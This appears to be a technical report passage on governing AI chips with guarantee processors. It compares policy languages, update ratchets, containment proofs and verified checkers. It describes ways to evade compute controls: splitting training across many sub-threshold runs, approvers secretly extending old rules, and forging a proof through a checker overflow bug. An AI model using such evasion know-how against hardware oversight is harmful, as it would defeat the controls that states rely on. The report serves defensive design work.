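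Petrie and colleagues describe a workaround that is harder to stop. A developer could train many small models separately and send each question to the one that handles it best. Every run would stay below the limit, and a guarantee processor could not easily detect that its model was part of a larger system. Enforcing a rule against this might require comparing many training runs for suspicious similarities. Cedar can't make that comparison, and Datalog could make it only if trusted code had already measured the similarities.

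General-purpose logic would therefore be most useful for creating new measurements, which are the main bottleneck. With a restricted policy language, new measurements have to wait for a firmware update.

This delay would matter most in an emergency. A table could express many emergency measures, such as lowering a limit, requiring a new licence or slowing every chip to level 1. But suppose researchers discovered that one unusual kind of training was dangerous and no existing fact could identify it. An authority using a restricted language would have to slow or stop harmless work as well until the new firmware was ready. General-purpose policies would let it send out a detector as soon as someone had written one, but that would mean running new code on every chip with almost no time to check it.

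## Rules that limit future rules

A state that accepts guarantee processors in its data centres has to consider what policies later signers might send to those processors. A new policy could make chips report every workload, or slow down a type of chip that one state uses more than others. Dalrymple therefore wanted updates that could "irreversibly restrict the set of potential future policies".

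Voting rules give some protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign each update, so that any of them can veto it. If updates need just k of n votes, a state can block one alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. (The volume gives the threshold as n − k, which is one too low. If an update needs three of five votes and a state holds two, the others can still pass it.) But governments change, and Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change who approves later updates. Limits on what policies can contain would apply even when all the signers agree.

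### Update lifetimes and baseline rulesets

The third flexHEG volume describes an arrangement in which each update specifies its own lifetime, and the chip locks if the owner hasn't installed a newer one before that lifetime ends. The first versions might last only a month so that developers could fix bugs quickly.

Expiry also lets any approver with a veto eventually stop every chip by refusing to sign anything. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could use this to disable everyone else's. The volume's solution is to let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version unchanged. But if an extension needs too few signatures, an approver could agree to a stricter update and then secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. Approvers could make this harder by keeping their signing keys in guarantee processors that number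 everything they sign and will not sign conflicting versions.

A baseline ruleset makes expiry less drastic by giving a chip a simple, fixed policy to fall back on when its licence or current rules expire. The volume compares it to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation on a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside world. It could also allow particular workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as running one model with certain safeguards. Petrie and colleagues point out that if authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models might not need a licence.

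Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback that slows the chip but that nobody can revoke. They find it hard to choose how slow the fallback should be, because a fast one would leave little room for governance and a very slow one would be almost the same as having no fallback.

### Ratchets and binding commitments

A ratchet allows successive policies to change in only one direction. The third volume considers a ratchet under which policies can only become more permissive, and rates it as easier to implement than other rules about future rules. It suggests that authorities could get much the same effect by not forcing updates, since owners would install only those that benefit them. Optional updates are weaker than a true ratchet, because an owner may give up one permission to gain a more valuable one.

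A ratchet could suit a world in which a major AI incident had convinced governments that AI was dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. New chips would initially block every workload above a moderate number of operations, and later policies would add exceptions for workloads that proved safe. But authorities could not introduce a new kind of control later, and better algorithms might eventually make workloads below the threshold dangerous.

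In a binding commitment, a chip's owner accepts a policy for a fixed period and cannot cancel it, and other parties can verify this. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners renew well before their commitments expire, so that everyone else has advance warning if an owner fails to renew.

The flexHEG volumes suggest that chips are unlikely to enforce such limits soon. The third calls baseline rulesets very challenging for early devices and expresses doubt that anyone could precisely define a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states. Petrie and colleagues write that the limits need a bottom layer of firmware that no update can replace, so developers would have to get that layer right the first time. They also see little guarantee that those with the power to set rules would limit themselves. They think chips that only verify claims, with no forced updates, are probably the best way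 to protect owners.

### Limits as containment checks

"Backdoor" and "phoning home" are hard to define, but parts of these limits have an exact meaning. One policy contains another if it allows every request that the other allows. Each limit then becomes a test that a new policy must pass:

| Limit | Test for each new policy |
|---|---|
| Ratchet toward permissiveness | The new policy contains the previous one |
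| Baseline that applies at all times | The new policy contains the baseline |
| Commitment never to allow certain work | A fixed policy that allows everything else contains the new policy |

If a chip has both a baseline and a commitment, the fixed policy for the commitment must contain the baseline. Otherwise, no new policy could pass both tests.

Suppose the old policy allows clusters of up to 1,024 chips with a valid licence. A proposed update allows up to 2,048 chips, but also requires a known location. The new limit is twice as high, so a signer might assume that the update is more permissive. Two requests show that neither policy contains the other:

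| Chips | Valid licence? | Known location? | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Yes | No | Allow | Deny |
| 1,500 | Yes | Yes | Deny | Allow |

The first request breaks the ratchet. To find it systematically, a reviewer looks for a request that the old policy allows and the new one denies:

```
(licence and chips <= 1024)
and not (licence and location and chips <= 2048)
```

Any request that satisfies the first line has a licence and fewer than 2,048 chips, so it can satisfy the second line only if its location is unknown. The author can repair the update by keeping the old rule and adding the new one beside it:

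```
permit (principal, action == Action::"startWorkload", resource)
when { context.licenceValid && resource.chips <= 1024 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"startWorkload", resource)
when {
  context.licenceValid && context.locationKnown &&
  resource.chips <= 2048
};
```

Mistakes like this are easy to make. In an AWS example, an author splits a photo-sharing policy into three simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private files. AWS's analysis tool classifies the new version as less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos. The tool puts every pair of policies into one of four classes: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The original chip update is incomparable with the old policy, and the repaired one is more permissive than it.

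### Which formats always allow the check

An algorithm can always compare two policies written as fixed tables. In the example, the limits 1,024 and 2,048 divide chip counts into three ranges, and the licence and the location can each be valid or not, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Each policy gives the same answer to every request within a case, so one test per case is enough. The number of cases can double with each additional yes-or-no fact, so policies with 30 such facts could have more than a billion cases and would need a solver.

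**Cedar.** The question is also decidable in Cedar, and one of Torlak's five verified analyses answers it.

Containment between recursive Datalog policies is undecidable, so no automatic check for a ratchet works in every case. Some limits can still be checked if the policies have no negation. If the baseline has no recursion, a reviewer can test a new policy against it, even a recursive one, by supplying only the facts that each baseline rule needs. For commitments, Bourhis and colleagues show that only the containing policy has to be guarded, while the new policy can be any recursive one.

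**General programs.** The question is undecidable here too, and an instruction budget makes it decidable only in principle.

A chip can enforce some limits on future policies without comparing policies. To guarantee baseline permissions, it can run a baseline policy and the current policy on each request and allow the request if either policy does. To keep a commitment, it can require both a fixed policy and the current policy to allow the request. This works in any language whose policies always terminate. But the current policy alone no longer describes what the chip will do. An update meant to remove a baseline permission would install normally and have no effect, so signers would have to read the policies together. A ratchet built this way would also have to keep every earlier policy and run them all.

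### Checking a solver's answer with a small program

Anyone can check a solver's counterexample by running both policies on the request, but a report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) explains why this matters for security and reports finding four solvers that sometimes wrongly report that a problem has no solution. A solver with such a bug could let through an update that secretly removes a right.

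Torlak's work on Cedar removes much of the other code from the trusted computing base. Her framework, SymCert, has about 2,200 lines of executable Lean code and 21,700 lines of proofs. The proofs still depend on the solver being correct.

A solver can remove that assumption by writing down its reasoning. For the repaired update, the proof might look like this:

1. Suppose the old policy allows a request and the new policy denies it.
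2. The old policy allows it, so the licence is valid.
3. The old policy allows it, so there are at most 1,024 chips.
4. The new policy denies it, so its first rule does not match. Either the licence is invalid or there are more than 1,024 chips.
5. Steps 2 and 4 imply that there are more than 1,024 chips, which contradicts step 3.

As in Sun's method for eBPF, a small checker can confirm each step, so nobody has to trust the solver. An update could therefore carry its own proof, and the guarantee processor could handle it as follows:

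1. The update's author runs a solver on an ordinary computer and attaches the proof to the new policy.
2. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and parses the policy.
3. Its own code translates the old and new policies into the formula "some request is allowed by the old policy and denied by the new one".
4. The checker confirms that the proof starts from exactly this formula and ends in a contradiction.
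5. The processor installs the policy if the proof passes, and otherwise keeps the old one.

The chip has to build the formula itself because the author could otherwise submit a correct proof about different policies. Philipp found a solver that accidentally produced valid proofs about a problem other than the one it had received. The parts of SymCert that build the formula are about 1,460 lines of Lean. A chip would need a version in a language such as C, and evidence that this version matches the Lean code.

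Small checkers can also have bugs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 in the checker that Sun proposed for the Linux kernel. One of the checker's rules for comparing products ignored overflow. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 gives −128, so the rule could "prove" a false statement. Cai and colleagues used this rule to write a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any formula. On an AI chip, a forged proof like this could get any signed update past the ratchet.

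The replacement, Keel, comes with machine-checked proofs that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution, and that its running time and memory grow at most in proportion to the input. It was 1.3 times as fast as the original checker overall, and it checked about 99% of proofs in 12 to 13 microseconds each. The proof that the C code matches its Lean specification is more than 52,000 lines long, but a chip would not need to store it. The code that must still be trusted includes the C compiler and the tool that prints the C code.

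Keel handles yes-or-no values and numbers of fixed size. The example policies use little else, but Cedar's formulas can also involve text, sets and groups. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a tool that turns proofs from cvc5, the solver that SymCert uses, into proofs that Lean's small core can check. The tool supports about 200 of cvc5's more than 660 proof rules and leaves any step it can't convert for a person to prove. Governments could use such a tool before signing, when they have plenty of time and computing power, but a limit that binds the signers themselves still needs a checker on the chip.

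### Proofs when no general method exists

Undecidability is less of an obstacle if updates carry proofs, because whoever writes an update needs a proof only for that update. Checking the proof is decidable even if the policies are arbitrary programs.

Authors can also write updates that are easy to prove compliant. Adding a permit rule to a Cedar policy never removes a permission, and neither does adding a rule to a Datalog policy without negation or totals. If an update keeps every old rule and adds only rules of these kinds, a program can confirm that the update satisfies the ratchet by comparing the old and new text.

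Containment between recursive Datalog policies is undecidable, so some harmless updates will have no proof. If every true containment had a proof, a computer could settle any case by searching for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, since one search would eventually succeed. The chip would have to reject the updates without proofs, and others whose proofs are too hard to find in an emergency. For Cedar and fixed tables, a solver can in principle always find the answer, though perhaps slowly.

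Proofs may also become easier to produce. Philipp had AI agents write all the code and proofs for his checkers, while a person reviewed only the specifications. An authority that relied on this method would still have to review the statement each proof establishes.

### When a fact changes its meaning

Containment tests compare policies over the facts they mention, so they can't detect a change in how those facts are defined. Suppose a firmware update changes the `chips` fact from the number of chips directly linked to a device to the number in the whole cluster. The policy file is unchanged and passes every containment test, but operators whose chips have few direct links and belong to large clusters lose permission to use them.

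An authority can have the same effect without changing any code. Both example policies require a valid licence, so a regulator can shut down every cluster by no longer issuing licences. A ratchet on the policy does not limit that power. The operators of landmark servers have similar power over the location condition.

A baseline should therefore depend only on facts that no outside party controls, such as the size of a cluster or the hash of an approved workload. The code that measures those facts would also have to stay fixed. Developers could give each fact a version, such as `chips_v1`, and keep the old measurement running beside any new one. This would preserve the baseline's meaning, but it would add to the code that nobody can change.

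The comparison must also allow for facts that the old policy never used. If the reviewers' tool assumed every location was known, it would report that the original update in the example was more permissive. Cedar's tool compares both policies under a single schema, so signers have to check the schema's assumptions as well as the policies.

### Mistakes that nobody can fix

If updates can only add permissions, authorities can correct a policy that allows too little but not one that allows too much. For example, if the old rule mistakenly used "or" instead of "and", any chip with a licence could join a cluster of any size. Correcting the mistake would remove permissions, so the chip would reject the update.

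Petrie and Aarne warn that if someone finds a security flaw in a baseline, or fallback version, developers can't repair it without the users' cooperation. Petrie and colleagues add that irrevocably approving a model is risky because the model's dangers may become clear only long after release. The permanent firmware also has to keep checking signatures for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that resist quantum computers, but the firmware could not replace those signatures if someone broke them.

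Proofs don't solve this problem. Philipp's system prevents AI agents from changing a specification after review, but he notes that a wrong specification can be frozen too, which even a perfect checker would then enforce.

Each way to reduce the damage weakens the guarantee. A limit could expire after a year, as a binding commitment does, which would cap both how long a mistake lasts and how long anyone can rely on the guarantee. A chip could accept a stricter patch if its owner signed it along with the approvers. Honest owners could then fix flaws, but an owner exploiting a flaw could refuse to sign. A larger majority could be given the power to override the baseline, but then a state would again depend on how other governments vote.

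## How restricted languages grow and where the trusted code ends up

Authorities that choose a small policy language will eventually need a rule it can't express, and they may want to extend the language. SQL and eBPF both started with tight limits that developers later relaxed. A small language keeps the trusted computing base small only if its designers reject most extensions and other trusted code doesn't take over the work the language can't do.

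### Recursion and arithmetic in SQL

Before 1999, a standard SQL query could not follow a chain of unknown length, such as a model's ancestry. The 1999 standard added recursive queries. *Compiling Linear Datalog to SQL for Program Analysis* (2026) explains that the standard allowed only linear recursion, in which each branch of the recursive part may refer only once to the table it is building.

This kind of recursion is safe by itself. *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (2024) identifies its theoretical basis as linear Datalog, which always stops because it can only combine existing items. But SQL also has arithmetic, which creates new values. In principle, this query counts forever:

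```
WITH RECURSIVE numbers(n) AS (
    SELECT 1
    UNION
    SELECT n + 1 FROM numbers
)
SELECT n FROM numbers;
```

UNION removes duplicate rows, so it would stop a query that kept finding the same rows, but `n + 1` produces a new value each time. *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries (Full Version)* (2025) notes that some databases, including SQL Server and Oracle, require UNION ALL, which keeps duplicates. In those databases, a loop in the data alone can make a query run forever.

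Recursion and arithmetic together can also do any computation. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Cyclic Tag System* gives a query by Andrew Gierth that imitates a very simple Turing-complete machine. The machine has a string of bits and a fixed list of shorter strings, which take turns. At each step, it deletes the first bit. If that bit was 1, it also adds the string whose turn it is to the end. With the list 110, 01, 0000 and the starting string 1, the machine runs like this:

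| Step | String before | String whose turn it is | String after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 01 | 1001 |
| 3 | 1001 | 0000 | 0010000 |
| 4 | 0010000 | 110 | 010000 |
| 5 | 010000 | 01 | 10000 |
| 6 | 10000 | 0000 | 00000000 |

The zeros then disappear one by one and the machine stops. With some other lists and starting strings it runs forever, and no algorithm can always tell which ones. The query is about 30 lines long and conforms to the 2003 SQL standard.

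SQL became Turing-complete because recursive queries combined with features it already had, though Sassaman and colleagues blamed the recursive queries. Reviewers who assess new features one at a time can miss such combinations. For example, if Cedar's developers let rules refer to themselves so that policies could follow long chains of licences, that recursion would combine with Cedar's existing arithmetic, and Cedar could no longer guarantee that every policy stops.

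### A decade of growth in eBPF

eBPF first appeared in Linux 3.18, in December 2014 (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, 2024). Developers then relaxed its limits step by step, usually for a practical reason. In 2019, for instance, Starovoitov raised the limits on program size and complexity on the grounds that the verifier had become much faster.

Since Linux 5.15, an eBPF program has also been able to set a timer that starts another piece of eBPF code later. Isovalent, a company whose engineers help develop eBPF, used timers to run Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die in each round. The Game of Life is Turing-complete on an unlimited grid. The eBPF version calculates one round, sets a two-second timer for the next and exits. The simulation therefore runs indefinitely, even though each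 round ends as the verifier requires.

Real memory is finite, so eBPF is Turing-complete only in the loose sense that applies to any real computer, but the demonstration supports Buterin's view that stored information matters more than whether a single run can loop forever. A guarantee processor that let policies store values and set timers could ensure that each run ends quickly and still host a policy that keeps computing indefinitely across runs.

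The verifier grew with the language:

| Linux version | Lines of code in the verifier |
|---|---|
| 3.18 (December 2014) | About 2,000 |
| 5.0 (March 2019) | 7,306 |
| 6.3 (April 2023) | 17,904 |
| 6.11 (September 2024) | More than 22,000 |

The middle two figures come from *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023). The other two come from *SoK*, by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, which reports that the verifier had grown to 11 times its original size. Counting methods differ. A chart by Jia and colleagues shows at most about 12,000 lines for Linux 6.1, released only four months before 6.3. Their count may be lower because they left out comments and blank lines.

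Some of this growth comes from single features. Jia and colleagues report that support for calls between eBPF functions took about 500 lines of code, and Huang and colleagues report that checking iterator-based loops took 595 in 2023.

More code also brought more bugs. Jia and colleagues found 22 security-related verifier bugs that kernel developers had fixed in 2021 and 2022. Huang and colleagues count 325 memory-error bugs that an automated testing service reported in all of eBPF from January 2016 on. More than half came after the start of 2023, though better testing may explain part of the rise. Gbadamosi and colleagues still call eBPF mature and safe. The bug counts and that assessment can both be right for eBPF's usual role, in which administrators load programs they chose themselves, but on an AI chip the people who write policies may be adversaries of the chip's owner.

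### Limits that held

One early limit survived, the maximum of 4,096 instructions for users without special privileges. It probably survived because few people pressed for more. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* reports that the Linux community had largely dismissed unprivileged eBPF as unsafe. The limits of a policy language for AI chips would face more pressure, because governments would keep wanting new rules.

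Cedar's developers had a better defence. When their solver could not analyse a feature they had already accepted, they withdrew it. An authority could adopt the same test, allowing only features its solver can analyse, before it has to refuse a popular one.

### An agent language that extends itself

*CBCL* (Hugo O'Connor, 2026, not the O'Connor who designed Simplicity) takes a more systematic approach. It describes the Common Business Communication Language (CBCL), a message format that AI agents can extend while they run. CBCL has eight basic message types, such as "tell" and "ask". An agent can define new types in a "dialect" and send the definition to other agents as an ordinary message. For example, a logistics dialect can define `track-shipment` as shorthand for a longer "tell" message to a tracking service.

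The receiving agent installs a dialect only if it follows three rules:

- No new message type may refer to itself, either directly or through other types.
- The dialect must state its own limits on nesting, output size and checking time, which cannot exceed 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second.
- The dialect may not redefine the eight basic types.

Each message in a dialect also has a wrapper that puts the dialect's name at the front, so the parser can pick the right grammar immediately. Without the name, a combination of two deterministic context-free languages may not be deterministic, because the parser might not know which of the two it is reading. O'Connor proved in Lean that the whole language stays deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. The slowest of the three checks took about two microseconds on a laptop-class processor.

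CBCL stays in its language class because a dialect can only abbreviate messages that an agent could write out in full using the basic types. As a result, a dialect can't add up a list of varying length, calculate a checksum over other fields, or check that a reply belongs to an earlier message. O'Connor leaves these jobs to application code. Chip rules would need to add up such lists to find the size of a training run spread over many clusters, and would need the reply check to match a licence to an earlier request.

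With the one-second limit, a fast chip could accept a dialect that a slow chip rejected, so the two could end up with different rules. A limit on the number of checking steps would give the same result on both.

### Where the missing work goes

Code outside CBCL has to do the work that the language leaves to applications, and such code can grow, as it did with eBPF. Jia and colleagues found that when developers wanted a new eBPF feature, they often added a helper function to the kernel instead of writing the feature in eBPF and getting it past the verifier. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding about 50 every two years.

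The verifier checks how a program calls a helper, but not what the helper does. Some helpers are trivial, such as one that looks up the number of the current process and calls no other kernel function. But about a third can reach at least 500 other functions, and one can reach more than 4,800. Jia and colleagues counted 18 security-related bugs in helpers in 2021 and 2022, almost as many as in the verifier. They conclude that a more expressive language would be safer, because developers would need fewer helpers.

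This is a serious objection to restricted languages, but it applies less to chip policies, because a policy in any language would need trusted code for signatures, time and operation counts. The choice of language mainly affects the work between measurement and decision, such as merging operation logs. This work may take a similar amount of code in firmware or in a policy, but the code in a policy could change with every update.

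Firmware could become the easy way around the language's limits, as helper functions did in Linux. A solver could then prove that a policy is harmless while the real decisions took place in a built-in function whose behavior the solver assumes without checking. Authorities could reduce this risk by requiring as many signatures for a new built-in function as for any other firmware change.

### What the code counts include

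Published code sizes are hard to compare, because each leaves out different things:

| Component | Published size | Trusted code that the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The eight-rule gate | 245 lines of description, which become 3,966 lines of C | The request reader (1,264 lines of F*), the login software, the proof tools and seL4 |
| Cedar's engine | About ten times the size of its Lean models | The code that supplies facts and checks signatures |
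| CBCL in Rust | About 11,000 lines, including 1,900 for the parser | The application code for everything that dialects can't do |
| eBPF verifier | More than 22,000 lines | The helpers and the compiler that turns eBPF into machine code |
| The original proof checker for eBPF | About 5,000 lines | The verifier, which writes the formula to check |

The gate's size depends on which code is counted, and including seL4 would add about 10,000 lines. The generated C includes the code that checks new policies. In a separate test without that code, Iammongkol and colleagues needed only 1,414 lines for eight rules.

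Replacing a verifier with a compiler can make the trusted code much larger. *SafeBPF* (2024) puts the Rust toolchain at about 1.6 million lines, more than 70 times the size of the eBPF verifier. But many other projects use the same compiler, so its bugs are more likely to be found.

A more powerful language doesn't need a larger engine. This short program can run a Turing-complete language if its registers hold numbers of any size:

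```
while program[i].op != "stop":
    step = program[i]
    i = i + 1
    if step.op == "add":
        reg[step.r] = reg[step.r] + 1
    if step.op == "subtract":
        reg[step.r] = reg[step.r] - 1
    if step.op == "jump if zero" and reg[step.r] == 0:
        i = step.target
```

A real chip would also need memory checks, an instruction budget and built-in functions for signatures, but an engine like this could still be much smaller than Cedar's. eBPF shows the same contrast. Its virtual processor has only 11 registers and a small instruction set, and most of the difficulty lies in predicting what a program will do before it runs.

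A restricted language mainly saves reviewers work and does not necessarily shrink the policy engine. With Cedar, a government can predict what a policy will do on its own computers before anyone signs it. The chip then needs only the engine, unless it must also enforce limits on the signers.

### Proving general-purpose code

The alternative is to write general-purpose code and prove it correct. Dalrymple argues that HACMS showed this is possible, and that in software "the defender just wins" when both sides are as capable as possible. This claim does not cover supply-chain tampering or physical attacks, which a chip's owner could attempt.

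Until recently, the main obstacle was labour. Iammongkol and colleagues report that seL4's 10,000 lines of code rest on about 480,000 lines of proof. Dalrymple gives adding Nvidia drivers to seL4 and verifying them as an example of unfinished work, and he expects it to take a great deal of effort. In 2025, he suggested that AI could perhaps already do some of it.

It is also much harder to prove a system correct after it has grown. *SafeBPF* describes three obstacles to verifying the whole eBPF verifier: it has no formal specification, it keeps growing, and new compiler features work against it. Cai and colleagues mention Agni, a tool that proves the correctness of one part of the verifier, the tracking of number ranges. Kernel developers now run Agni in their regular tests. An earlier project, ExoBPF, tried to attach proofs to eBPF programs, but the proofs were very large and the team disbanded.

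If an authority sent chips policies written in general-purpose code, it would need a new proof for each one, perhaps attached to the update. The theorem about the eight-rule gate, by contrast, already covers every table that fits the gate's format. A restricted language is therefore better for rules that change often, while general-purpose code with a proof suits the parts of a guarantee processor that rarely change.

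### AI-written proofs and AI-assisted bug-finding

Cai and colleagues designed Keel, the proved replacement for the eBPF proof checker, and chose the theorems. In 2026 they directed two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which helped write the checker, its C version and the proofs. The tools helped prove that the C code matches its specification, and helped produce a further 12,863 lines of proof about running time and memory.

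Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI tools to get the proofs right. But Lean can't check whether the theorems are the ones users need. Cai and colleagues also rely on their own description of how kernel functions behave.

The result is easy to extend. Cai and colleagues added 13 new proof rules with 633 lines of Lean, without changing any C function. AI assistants also contributed to CBCL's Lean proofs and Rust code, and Philipp relied on AI agents for his checkers. None of these projects measured how long the same work would have taken people alone, and a line count is a poor substitute because AI-written proofs may be longer than necessary.

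AI tools also helped find flaws by comparing the original checker's C code with the new specification. The project as a whole uncovered 13 bugs, and Cai and colleagues confirmed each one with separate evidence, such as a failed proof or a test input. The overflow bug in the rule for comparing products came to light because Lean rejected a proof of that rule. The checker also accepted some kinds of proof step without checking them, and these made up 7.2% of the steps in a collection of proofs for real programs. Ordinary use would not have exposed this, because correct proofs still passed.

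This checker had roughly one bug for every 400 lines, so careful review may not be enough even for code of about 5,000 lines. As AI makes such audits cheaper, attackers will be able to do them too, possibly over years, because a chip can stay in service long after its firmware was written. The most exposed code is the unproved code that a restricted language moves elsewhere, such as built-in functions, login software and meters. Designers can run the same tools before they ship a chip, but they must find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. A proof removes that disadvantage for the properties it covers.

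Making proofs easier to produce helps policies written in general-purpose languages more than those written in restricted ones, because solvers can already analyse restricted languages like Cedar automatically. If AI could reliably prove whatever a government wanted to know about an arbitrary program, the case for a restricted language would be much weaker.

Restricted languages would still have one advantage. A policy's author chooses which properties its attached proof covers, but a rival government will want to check others. A solver can usually do this for a Cedar policy. For an arbitrary program, an AI tool could search for a proof and find none, and the government would not know whether the policy was dangerous or the proof was just hard to find.
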